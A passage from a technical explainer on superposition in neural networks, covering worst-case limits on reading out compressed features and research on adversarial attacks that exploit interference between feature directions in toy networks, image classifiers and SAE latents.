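The 50 directions in their example also add up to the zero vector, so the overlaps of any one direction with all 50 must sum to zero. Since its overlap with itself is 1, its overlaps with the other 49 must sum to −1. This requires seven more negative overlaps than positive, or 28 negative and 21 positive, which is more than enough of each for the worst case to occur.

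The criterion becomes $k/7 + (k-1)/7 < 1$, or $2k - 1 < 7$, so the worst-case limit is 3 active features. With 4 active, a silent feature has a projection of 4/7 if all four overlap positively with it. An active feature has a projection of $1 - 3/7$, which is also 4/7, if the other three all overlap negatively with it. If both cases occur for the same feature, no bias can make the readout correct on both, because the projection is the same.

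Yet the paper's figure shows the readout recovering a set of six active features, with a bias of $-6/7$. Six active features can raise an inactive feature's projection to at most 6/7, so no inactive feature can fire with this bias. But the readout can miss an active feature. An active feature's projection is 1 plus five terms of $\pm 1/7$, and it exceeds 6/7 only if at least three of the five terms are positive. All six features in the figure meet this condition.

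This set is a lucky one, since only about one in fifty sets of six would pass with this bias if the signs behaved like independent draws. In such a small layer, the worst case ($\sqrt{25} = 5$) is close to the typical case ($25/\ln 50 \approx 6.4$). The difference becomes large only in wider layers.

### Can a better linear readout escape the limit?

So far the readout has used the feature's own direction. A network could learn a separate readout direction for each feature, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that this does not help much in the worst case. The paper asks how wide a layer must be for one linear map to return every strength to within $\varepsilon$, for every input with at most $k$ active features and strengths between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the readout directions. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order

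$$k^2 \ln n$$

is enough, and a width of order at least

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac nk$$

is necessary. The required width is thus nearly quadratic in $k$. Sparse optimisation, such as basis pursuit, needs a width of order only $k\ln(n/k)$. Doubling the number of active features then requires about twice the width for sparse optimisation and nearly four times the width for a linear map.

The first bound holds for any fixed $\varepsilon$, with a constant that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The second requires $\varepsilon > \sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, which allows $k$ up to 14 when $n = 65{,}536$ features and $\varepsilon = 1/2$. Shi and colleagues give a more cautious range for the second bound, with fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, $k$ at least 2 and growing no faster than $\ln n$, and sufficiently large $n$. Both bounds omit constants, so they show how the required width grows but do not give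 a limit for a particular network.

If the coherence is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features contribute less than $\varepsilon$ of interference in total. Random directions achieve a coherence of $\mu$ once $d$ is a few times $\ln n/\mu^2$, so substituting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives a sufficient width of a few times $k^2 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$.

The proof that the width is necessary identifies a set of features an attacker could exploit. It records the response of each readout to each feature in an $n \times n$ table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table has rank at most $d$ because everything passes through $d$ dimensions. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a low-rank table with such a diagonal must have some sizeable off-diagonal entries, which represent interference between features. Applied to every group of about $n/4k$ features, the theorem shows that each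 group contains a pair with interference above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some feature receives that much interference from at least $2k$ others. The interference from at least $k$ of these has the same sign, so activating those $k$ together causes an error larger than $\varepsilon$. A layer that is too narrow therefore always has a set of features whose interference adds up in this way, however training arranges the directions.

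For on/off features and $k$ below $\sqrt n$, the paper proves a lower bound of the same order for any readout that applies a bias and an increasing function, such as a ReLU, after the linear map. Such a function never reverses the order of two projections, so if the readout can separate active features from silent ones, a threshold on the projection can too.

Separate readout directions make coherence harder to interpret. In the paper's construction, the feature directions are all nearly parallel to one another, and so are the readout directions, yet one linear map still recovers every strength at a width of order $k^2\ln n$. The construction starts from nearly perpendicular directions, then adds one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector to every readout direction. These two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they barely affect the projections. The overlap that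 matters to an attacker is between the target's readout direction and the other features' directions, and high coherence among the features alone does not reveal it.

### An estimate for a layer of 4,096 dimensions

A direct calculation gives a useful number for a layer the size of Llama 3 8B's, which none of these theorems does. The calculation uses 65,536 random unit directions in 4,096 dimensions, features that are either on or off, and a threshold of 1/2. The overlap between two random directions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$.

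If $k$ randomly chosen features are active, the interference on a silent feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt k/64$. For $k = 55$ this is 0.116, so the threshold is $0.5/0.116 = 4.3$ standard deviations away. A normal variable exceeds that about 8 times in a million. With 65,481 silent features, we get

$$65{,}481 \times 0.000008 \approx 0.5$$

misfires per input on average, and about 40 per cent of inputs have at least one. An active feature is equally unlikely to fall below the threshold, and there are only 55 of them, so they add almost nothing. Below 55 the errors quickly become rare. With 40 active features, only about one input in 70 contains a misfire. With 80, an average input has 11.

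An attacker who wants to make a particular silent feature fire looks for the features that overlap with it most. Among 65,535 normal variables, the largest is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean and the ninth largest about 3.65. In this layer, those values correspond to overlaps of 0.067 and 0.057. The eight largest overlaps add up to 0.49, just short of the threshold, but the nine largest add up to 0.54, so activating those nine features makes the target fire. Fewer than one in $10^{20}$ random sets of nine would cause any misfire.

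According to the exact criterion, no choice of bias could protect the target. The nine largest positive overlaps and the eight largest negative ones add up in magnitude to $0.54 + 0.49 = 1.03$, which exceeds the squared length of 1. An attacker who can also choose the target needs slightly fewer features, because some directions have larger overlaps than others.

A higher threshold helps against random interference because silent features vastly outnumber active ones, which leaves many more chances for a false alarm than for a missed feature. Li and colleagues show that the best threshold is above 1/2. At 5/8, this layer can have about 80 random features active at roughly the error rate that 55 produced before. The higher threshold is only a partial defense against an attacker. Making a silent feature fire now takes 11 active features instead of nine, but silencing an active one takes only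 seven well-chosen others, for a total of eight active features.

Better directions would do the opposite, helping against an attacker much more than against chance. If every overlap had the smallest size that the Welch bound allows, 0.015, the attacker would need 34 features. The typical interference would fall by only about 3 per cent, because random directions already have nearly the smallest possible average squared overlap. (No equiangular tight frame exists at exactly these dimensions, because $1/\mu$ would have to be an odd whole number and it is about 66.1.)

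The figure of 55 is probably too high for a real network, for two reasons that Li and colleagues quantify under their assumptions. First, $k$ must count every active feature in the layer, including those the readout ignores. If the features of interest are only a quarter of the active directions, and the rest are independent of them, the layer must be four times as wide. Second, later layers often need combinations of features. When $n = k^4$, a single threshold layer that detects every pair of active features needs $50k\ln k$ dimensions, compared with $18k\ln k$ for reading individual features, with the best threshold in each case.

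### Directions from trained models

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether the worst case is better or worse for trained directions than for random ones. They took 40 published sets of directions from language models, 24 of them learned by SAEs and 16 from the output weights of a small model's internal layers. For each set, they computed a number of active features at which there is certain to be at least one feature for which every linear readout with a threshold fails in the worst case, even a readout designed for that feature.

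The test relies on the fact that a linear threshold can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it only if no weighted average of inputs with the feature equals a weighted average of inputs without it. If enough features are allowed to be active at once for two such averages to be equal, no readout direction and bias can classify every input in those averages correctly.

Failure was guaranteed at between 13 and 45 active features. In all 40 cases, this was 4 to 40 fewer features than for the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The 13 to 45 range is higher than the estimate of nine partly because it allows the best possible readout for each feature, and partly because the method finds a point where failure is guaranteed, which may be well past the point where failure begins.

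The cause is that some directions in the trained sets are much harder than others to separate from the rest, and the readout fails on those first. This unevenness seems to reflect what the model has learned. When another group used the same recipe to train SAEs on a randomly initialised copy of a small language model, the average interference under the best linear readout was close to the theoretical minimum in all ten layers compared.

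Borobia and colleagues stress that their thresholds describe the worst case for a single feature and do not predict failures in ordinary use. Some of the SAEs in their sample, trained on the language model Pythia-160m, activate 64 latents on each input. This is above every threshold they measured, so some combinations of that many active latents would make any linear readout fail. This does not establish that real text produces those combinations, and an SAE's directions may not match the model's own features.

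### Comparing the readouts

The table compares the limits for the example layer. The limits for the simple readout assume on/off features, and the worst-case one is for an ordinary target. The limits for basis pursuit assume non-negative strengths and are the Donoho–Tanner thresholds.

| Readout | Active features | Growth of the limit | Limit at $d$ = 4,096, $n$ = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and threshold | Random | $d/\ln n$ | About 55, or 80 with a better threshold |
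| Projection and threshold | Chosen by an attacker | $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms | About 8 |
| Basis pursuit | Random | $d/\ln(n/d)$ | About 830 |
| Basis pursuit | Chosen by an attacker | $d/\ln(n/d)$ | About 210 |
| Exhaustive search | Chosen by an attacker | $d/2$ | 2,048 |

The gap between the typical and the worst case therefore depends on the readout. For basis pursuit, the typical-case and worst-case limits differ by a factor of about four in this layer. Both limits are fixed fractions of $d$ when $n/d$ is fixed, so the factor stays the same if the layer widens and the number of features grows in proportion.

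As a layer grows, the number of active features the simple readout tolerates on ordinary inputs rises much faster than the number an attacker needs. With four times as many dimensions and features, the same calculation gives about 190 instead of 55 for ordinary inputs and about 16 instead of nine for an attacker, so the ratio between them rises from six to twelve.

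## How interference makes a silent feature fire

In the example layer of 4,096 dimensions, an attacker who can switch features fully on needs nine well-chosen ones to make a silent feature fire. In adversarial examples, though, the attacker can usually change every part of the input, but only by a small total amount. This amount is usually measured by the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Under this restriction, the best attack uses almost every feature at once.

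Suppose the attacker adds an amount $\delta_i$ to the strength of each feature $i$ except the target $j$. The target's projection then changes by

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \delta_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

For a change of fixed length $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ is proportional to the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$. Features that overlap positively with the target get slightly stronger, and features that overlap negatively get slightly weaker. The projection rises by $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. For random directions that sum is about $n/d$, so

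$$\text{rise} \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac nd}$$

In the example layer, $n/d$ is 16, so a change of length 0.125 raises the target's projection to the threshold of 1/2. This change alters a typical feature's strength by only 0.0005. Switching on nine features at full strength is a change of length 3, 24 times as long.

Gorton and Lewis describe this attack. It is aligned interference, even though it changes nearly every feature, because it depends on the sign of each change. A random change of the same length would typically move the target by 0.002, which is 256 times less than this attack does. However, about half of the attack's changes reduce a feature's strength, which is impossible for a silent feature if strengths are never negative. An attacker who can only increase strengths needs a change of length about 0.18.

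### Vulnerability in networks that reconstruct their input

Elhage and colleagues tested this attack in 2022 on their toy networks, which compress a list of feature strengths and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, adjusting the input step by step in whichever direction increased the error. This worked badly on very sparse inputs because the output ReLUs were at zero 99 per cent of the time, so small changes to the input had no effect and gave the search no direction. They therefore computed the best perturbation for each output directly from the table of overlaps, $W^\top W$, and used the most damaging one. With perturbations limited to 10 per cent of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

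Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in 2025. They trained 30 networks that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, and varied the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.1. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features. With the same kind of computed attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

The formula above helps explain why the correlation is so high. According to the formula, the attack moves its target by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/d}$, so the squared error on that output grows in proportion to $n/d$, the number of features per dimension. The formula ignores the bias and the ReLU, but the trained networks in the experiment still followed it.

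For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a more conventional attack that adds a little noise to the input and then takes one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One plausible reason is that strengthening one feature in a pair pushes the other's projection below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

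A drawback of comparing networks trained at different sparsities is that the test inputs change along with the geometry. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer output ReLUs open and so give an attack fewer routes to the output.

### Pulling a decision boundary back to the input

Stevinson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a classifier. Each toy input contains a block of numbers for each of $n$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network compresses the input linearly into $d$ dimensions, and a second linear map computes a score for each class. Because the task defines the correct answer for every possible input, they can check whether an altered input still belongs to its original class, which they would have to assume with photographs.

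Write $x$ for the input, $w_i$ for the direction in which the encoder stores input number $i$ (column $i$ of $W$), and $r_c$ for the readout direction of class $c$. The score of class $c$ is then $r_c \cdot Wx$. An attacker who wants class $t$ to overtake the current winner $s$ has to raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(r_t - r_s)\cdot W\delta \;=\; \delta \cdot W^\top (r_t - r_s)$$

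By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points along the vector on the right:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W^\top(r_t - r_s)}{\lVert W^\top(r_t - r_s)\rVert}$$

The difference $r_t - r_s$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so moving along it in the layer raises the score of $t$ relative to $s$ fastest. Multiplying by $W^\top$ maps this direction back through the encoder to the input. Each input number changes in proportion to $w_i \cdot (r_t - r_s)$, which measures how strongly its direction $w_i$ points towards the target class and away from the source.

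Without compression, the network can give every class its own perpendicular direction. The formula then changes only the evidence for $t$ and $s$, so when the network switches its answer, the correct answer has switched too. With compression, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions are closer to $t$'s than to $s$'s, or the reverse.

If the readout directions equal the feature directions and form a tight frame, we can calculate how much this helps the attacker. The difference between the two scores moves exactly $n/d$ times as far as the true difference in evidence. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the network's margin shrinks three times as fast as the true difference, and about two-thirds of the squared perturbation falls on the 88 classes not involved in the attack.

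The arrangement of the directions matters as well as the ratio. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where classes 1 and 2 have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If class 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, it is equally close to both, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves its evidence alone. If it points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead, the formula gives changes in the proportions

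$$\delta_1 : \delta_2 : \delta_3 = -1 : 1 : -\sqrt2$$

The largest change is now to the evidence for class 3, although both networks squeeze three classes into the same two dimensions.

The formula is exact only for a pair of classes. If a third class lies between $s$ and $t$, its score may overtake both before $t$'s score overtakes $s$'s, and an attacker aiming for $t$ then has to account for the boundary with that class too.

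### Separating superposition from linearity

This derivation holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so an attack that follows the formula is not by itself evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

For their first result, Stevinson and colleagues attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. They measured the cosine similarity between each successful perturbation and the formula, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, against 0 for random directions. But in a linear network, the gradient of the difference between two scores is $W^\top(r_t - r_s)$, so a method that follows gradients would almost inevitably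 match the formula, which weakens the result.

An independent replication in 2026 supports the same point experimentally. It found similarities of 1.00 at all three sizes, probably because its search continued after the network's answer first changed. The similarities were just as high in networks without compression, where the attacks failed.

Attacks without access to the gradient are a better test. In the network with 90 classes, a method that estimates slopes by comparing scores at nearby inputs reached a similarity of 0.79, and a method that tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones reached 0.55. Some of this similarity is automatic, because any successful perturbation has to cross a boundary. In the replication, random perturbations that succeeded in a network of this size had an average similarity of 0.21.

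The evidence for superposition comes from the controls. In one, Stevinson and colleagues set the number of dimensions equal to the number of classes, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any budget they tried. An attempt counted as a success only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. In another, they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

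They also varied the number of classes while holding the number of dimensions fixed. The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack with a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension ($n/d$) | $d=2$, original | $d=2$, replication | $d=5$, original | $d=5$, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
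| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily as compression increases in all four columns. Comparing across the columns suggests that the number of classes is not the main cause, although adding classes gives each input more close rivals and could lower robustness without any superposition. A network with 8 classes in 2 dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1 per cent, while one with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had 87.2 per cent. In the replication, the figures were 18.7 and 70.5 per cent.

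Robust accuracy without compression was only 92.0 per cent in five dimensions, although no attack on an uncompressed network succeeded. Robust accuracy also counts as errors any inputs that the network got wrong before the attack, and clean accuracy only had to exceed 95 per cent, but this may not explain the whole gap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that extra dimensions improve robustness at a given ratio of classes to dimensions. In the replication this held clearly only at a ratio of 4, and at a ratio of 2 the wider network was less robust. The replicators trained their networks four times as long. They also restarted each attack from several random points, as the paper describes, although its released code does not do this.

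### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that someone trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues explain this by shared geometry. Suppose a second network has the same feature and readout directions as the first, except that a rotation $Q$ has turned all of them together. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, the pulled-back vector is the same:

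$$(QW)^\top(Qr_t - Qr_s) = W^\top Q^\top Q\,(r_t - r_s) = W^\top(r_t - r_s)$$

The best attack on one network is therefore also the best attack on the other, even though their activation vectors look quite different. In this exact form the result is almost trivial, because the same cancellation makes every score identical, so the two networks compute the same function. The interesting question is whether separately trained networks come close to doing so.

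How often attacks transferred between networks depended on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions under three conditions and tested 45 pairs of networks in each. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When each class tended to be active together with one partner, 33 per cent transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours on it tended to be active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

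Larger networks showed the same pattern in their geometry. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' tables of overlaps was 0.17 for independent inputs, 0.25 for paired ones and 0.80 for the circle. Superposition therefore predicts that attacks will transfer only if the data also constrain which features end up close together, as the strong correlations in natural images and text plausibly do.

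The replicators found that similarity and transfer rose in the same order, with different magnitudes, but they disagreed about how the constraint works. Stevinson and colleagues propose that networks place features that often occur together at right angles to keep them from interfering. The replicators saw this only when the layer had spare capacity. In layers with less capacity, these features moved towards each other until they nearly shared a direction.

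### Training toy networks to resist attack

If superposition causes vulnerability, then training a network on adversarial examples should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly and found that the training did reduce it, but the attacks had to be 80 per cent as long as the input to eliminate it.

Gorton and Lewis used a more realistic budget of 10 per cent and trained on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the resulting networks stored fewer features and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks, and their features interfered with each other about half as much on average. This comparison changes superposition while keeping the data the same, so it avoids the drawback of comparing different sparsities. The networks trained on attacked inputs were also less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement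 of directions seems to matter here too.

Gorton and Lewis also compared which features became active in ordinary and robust networks. In an ordinary network, a clean input activated a few features that interfered little with each other, while an attacked input activated many that interfered. In a robust network, clean and attacked inputs activated similar numbers of features. The extra activity in the ordinary network does not show dense overload, because those features were selected for their effect on the error. None of the toy studies included the simpler test of activating many features at random.

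Elimadi (2026) found in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training led a network to drop more features than ordinary training did in a network of the same size, and that the dropped features had more harmful interference. The features it kept tended to be paired with a feature pointing in the opposite direction. In a second experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, including two at which ordinary networks kept all 100.

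Elimadi interprets this as the network discarding non-robust features, which are useful on clean data but easy to disturb. The result is clear-cut partly because the attack was so large compared with the weak features. An average input has a length of around 10, mostly from strong features, so a budget of 10 per cent is about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attack of this size can create or erase a weak feature directly, whether or not that feature's direction overlaps with others, so the experiment does not separate the effects of interference from those of weakness.

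Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They trained an SAE on a network's activations, computed each latent's share of the total activation, and converted the entropy of those shares into an effective number of features. If all the latents in use have equal shares, this number equals the number of latents in use. In toy models with known features, it correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

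They then applied the measure to networks with a single hidden layer that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 8 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features on every task. With 512 units, it increased the number, even when the network classified all ten digits. They conclude that a network can add features for defence if it has spare capacity, but otherwise has to remove some.

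This rules out the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because the measure counts features, not the overlaps between their directions. A wide network could store more features and still have fewer overlaps that add up to activate any one target feature.

### A 3 and a 0 that read as a 5

All of these attacks make many tiny changes with no obvious meaning. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley of the security firm NCC Group instead combined a few features that were legitimately present in the picture. They propose that training pushes a network to handle interference between features that occur together in its data, but not between features that never do.

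The network turns an MNIST image into 128 features and then splits into two branches. One branch classifies the digit directly from the features. The other compresses the features into two dimensions, recovers them with the ReLU readout, and passes them to the same final classifier. Compression lowered accuracy on ordinary test images only slightly, from 95.81 per cent to 94.34 per cent. Most of the 128 features never fired, and nearly 40 shared the two dimensions.

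In those two dimensions, the feature directions typical of a 5 lie between those typical of a 3 and those typical of a 0. Wilkinson and Anley added the image that most activates one feature of a 3 to the image that most activates one feature of a 0. Before compression, these two features were the most active. After compression, the activation vector pointed towards the 5s, several features of a 5 fired, and the compressed branch classified the image as a 5 with high confidence. The direct branch gave no clear classification, but slightly favoured 3.

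They then drew an image by hand in pure black and white, combining the strokes of a 3 and a 0. It activated one feature of a 0 and two of a 3, and no others. The compressed branch again classified the image as a 5. Both branches receive the same features, so the compression must have caused the difference in their outputs.

This is a very pure case of aligned interference, produced by two or three strong features without a gradient search. It is unusually easy in two dimensions because, with ten digits arranged around a circle, the sum of two directions always points between them, often toward another digit. In the example layer, by contrast, the sum of two random feature directions typically overlaps with a third by only about 0.02.

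To see whether larger models might be vulnerable, Wilkinson and Anley measured the overlaps between 65,000 SAE directions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. On average, a direction's largest overlap was 0.49 and its 27th largest was 0.25. Random directions in a layer of that size would have a largest overlap of about 0.1 or less. By these figures, four of the features closest to a target could together produce a full-strength reading of it.

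That estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. Many of the largest overlaps are likely to be between features with related meanings, as the authors acknowledge, and making a model register one city by mentioning four others would be of little use to an attacker. The calculation also uses only the SAE's decoder directions, which reconstruct the activation vector, while these SAEs compute their latents with separate encoder weights.

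### What limits an attacker in a real network

An attacker can set the strength of each feature directly in a toy network, but in a real one controls only pixels or words, and earlier layers determine which features those activate. For small changes to an image, the formula of Stevinson and colleagues still applies if we replace the encoder $W$ with the local slopes of all the earlier layers, which describe how much each activation responds to each pixel. If the earlier layers barely respond to the pixel changes that would push the activations in the ideal direction, the attack may require a large change to the image. Text can't be changed by small amounts. Replacing one word switches whole groups of features on and off, including some that may work against the attack.

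Losing access to most features would not hinder the attacker much. If only one feature in a hundred were available in the example layer, or about 655 out of 65,536, the attacker would need 14 full-strength features instead of nine to make a target fire, because even a small random sample contains some fairly large overlaps.

Limits on combinations are more serious. All 14 features must be active on the same input and in the same layer, and some pairs cannot be active together. Wilkinson and Anley point out that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a separate activation vector for each token, and features interfere only within the same vector. The attention mechanism determines what is copied from one token's vector to another's. It learned to gather combinations that are useful for ordinary text, but the attack needs combinations that ordinary text never produces.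 Wilkinson and Anley consider it unclear whether an attacker could make attention collect the right features. In general, nobody has mapped which combinations real inputs can produce.

Many networks also normalise their activations, rescaling each vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. None of the toy networks above does this, and Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of normalisation on superposition to future work. In the example layer, normalisation would affect the two kinds of attack very differently.

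The length of the activation vector for $k$ random full-strength features is about $\sqrt k$. Suppose normalisation always restores the length that is usual for 30 active features. If an attacker activates 400 at random, it divides everything by about 3.7:

- Interference on a silent feature has a typical size of 0.09, the same as with 30 active features. Without normalisation it would be 0.31.
- An active feature that should read 1 reads about 0.27, which is below the threshold of 1/2.

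Dense overload would therefore silence active features instead of making silent ones fire. Aligned interference would weaken only slightly. Adding nine chosen features to 30 unrelated ones lengthens the vector by only 14 per cent, so the target's projection falls from 0.54 to 0.47, just below the threshold. Adding a tenth raises it to about 0.52.

It is also uncertain how an error affects later layers. Gorton and Lewis argue that errors compound, because each false activation becomes an input to the next layer, where it can contribute to further interference. They could not test this in their toy networks, which have only one hidden layer.

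Theoretical constructions show that errors don't have to compound across layers. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes networks whose features are on or off and whose layers only have to produce roughly correct values. If every feature reads at least 3/4 when it should be on and at most 1/4 when it should be off, a threshold restores exact ones and zeros, so no error carries over to the next layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) builds an error-correcting layer for features that remain in superposition. Its proof requires the incoming errors to be small and the number of active features to be below $d^{1/3}$, which is 16 in the example layer, and an attacker can try to violate both conditions.

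Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, found that random noise in neurons builds up only to a certain level as layers are added. Activation functions with slopes below 1 can prevent the build-up entirely, because each layer then shrinks the differences it receives, although every neuron still adds noise of its own. An error-correcting threshold cannot keep its slope below 1 everywhere. To turn 1/4 into 0 and 3/4 into 1, it has to rise by 1 over a distance of 1/2, an average slope of 2. It removes errors below 1/4 but enlarges errors above 1/2. If a false feature reaches 3/4, the threshold raises it to 1, as it would a true one.

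Error correction would thus stop an attacker from accumulating tiny errors over many layers, but it would also preserve a misfire once it had happened. Borobia and colleagues cite Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who perturbed the activations of trained large language models and found evidence that the models correct errors in specific features. If so, an attacker needs to push the target feature past its threshold within a single layer, and the later layers will then carry the false feature forward.

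## Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers don't know a trained image classifier's features in advance, so they cannot directly count how many an attack activates. Gorton and Lewis instead trained SAEs on the activations of ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers and counted the active latents for clean images and for images altered by two kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by the same amount according to the sign of the gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps and usually causes more misclassifications. The table gives the average number of active latents (L0) over 100,000 images per condition.

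| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Change under FGSM | Change under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | +28% | +12% |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | +29% | +28% |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | +10% | +23% |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | +3% | +39% |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | +2% | +179% |

The original chart of these results exaggerated the increases because of an error in the plotting code, which Gorton and Lewis corrected in September 2025.

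Both attacks raise the number of active latents at every stage. The effect of FGSM shrinks with depth and has almost vanished by the last stage, while the effect of PGD grows with depth and nearly triples the count there. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a multi-step attack is better at exploiting interference that has accumulated through the layers. They may be right, but they do not report how often either attack fooled the network. If FGSM often succeeded, a network can misclassify an image without an unusual number of active latents in its last stage.

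They also do not report the size of the attacks or compare them with random noise of the same size, so part of the increase could be a response to any unfamiliar change. Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise in an SAE study of a larger vision model, but they present that study as exploratory and show the counts only as histograms.

### Why more latents need not mean more features

Gorton and Lewis trained two types of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so its L0 cannot rise. The counts in the table must come from the other type, which computes each latent with a linear map and a ReLU. The hypothesis is about misfires in this same simple readout. An attack can push a latent past the SAE's threshold without the network itself detecting the corresponding feature.

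L0 also counts weakly and strongly active latents equally, so it can rise just because the activation vector gets longer. Suppose a latent has a bias of −0.2 and its projection on a clean image is 0.15, so it is inactive. If an attack doubles the length of the activation vector without changing its direction, the projection becomes 0.3 and the latent fires, although the mix of features is the same. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, but they used one mean and standard deviation for each network, which does not cancel a change in length on a single image.

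Comparing the counts with the recovery thresholds shows how far L0 may be from $k$. ResNet18's last stage has 512 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 latents, eight times as many. With 4,096 random directions and non-negative strengths, basis pursuit fails above about 135 active features. If L0 equaled $k$, clean images, with 126, would be just below this threshold and PGD images far above it, which looks like a clear case of dense overload.

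But the same assumptions give the wrong result for clean images. With 126 features active at equal strength, the interference on an inactive feature has a typical size of $\sqrt{126/512} \approx 0.5$, which equals the threshold of a simple readout. About 16 per cent of inactive features would then be wrongly read as active on every clean image, and the network could hardly classify anything. Either most of the active latents are weak or several of them describe the same feature. The width of 512 is also uncertain. Gorton and Lewis list 2,048 dimensions for the last stage, which would raise the basis pursuit threshold to about 540 and put the PGD images below it.

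### Robust networks and the size of their feature sets

Gorton and Lewis also compared an ordinary ResNet18 with three that other researchers had adversarially trained, each against longer perturbations than the last. They trained TopK SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active latents on each network. At every setting, the more robust the network was, the more accurately the SAE reconstructed its activations.

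Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower SAE error as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them are active on each image. Its feature directions also overlap more, which makes it harder for the SAE to attribute an activation to the right feature. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any other change to the network that would lower the error.

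Adversarial training could lower an SAE's reconstruction error without reducing superposition, by making the network extract less from each image. An SAE limited to eight latents will have a lower error on a network whose images each activate eight perpendicular features than on one whose images each activate 16, even though neither network has superposition. In their survey, Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that untested confounds limit what researchers can infer from reconstruction error about the number of features or their interference.

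Bereska and colleagues got a different result with their effective number of features, the measure based on the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The effective number fell by as much as half in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle layers and increased as much as fourfold in the deep layers. When they cut the network to a quarter of its normal width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

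As tasks became harder, the effect of adversarial training shifted towards fewer features. In smaller networks that distinguished only two classes, it increased the effective number of features up to twofold. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 per cent, and by more for pictures of clothing than for handwritten digits. These results fit their view that adversarial training adds defensive features only in networks with spare capacity, but the pattern has exceptions that they cannot explain. In some three-class tasks, weak adversarial training increased the number and strong training reduced it below its starting point. The ResNet-18 trend is also based on only four network widths.

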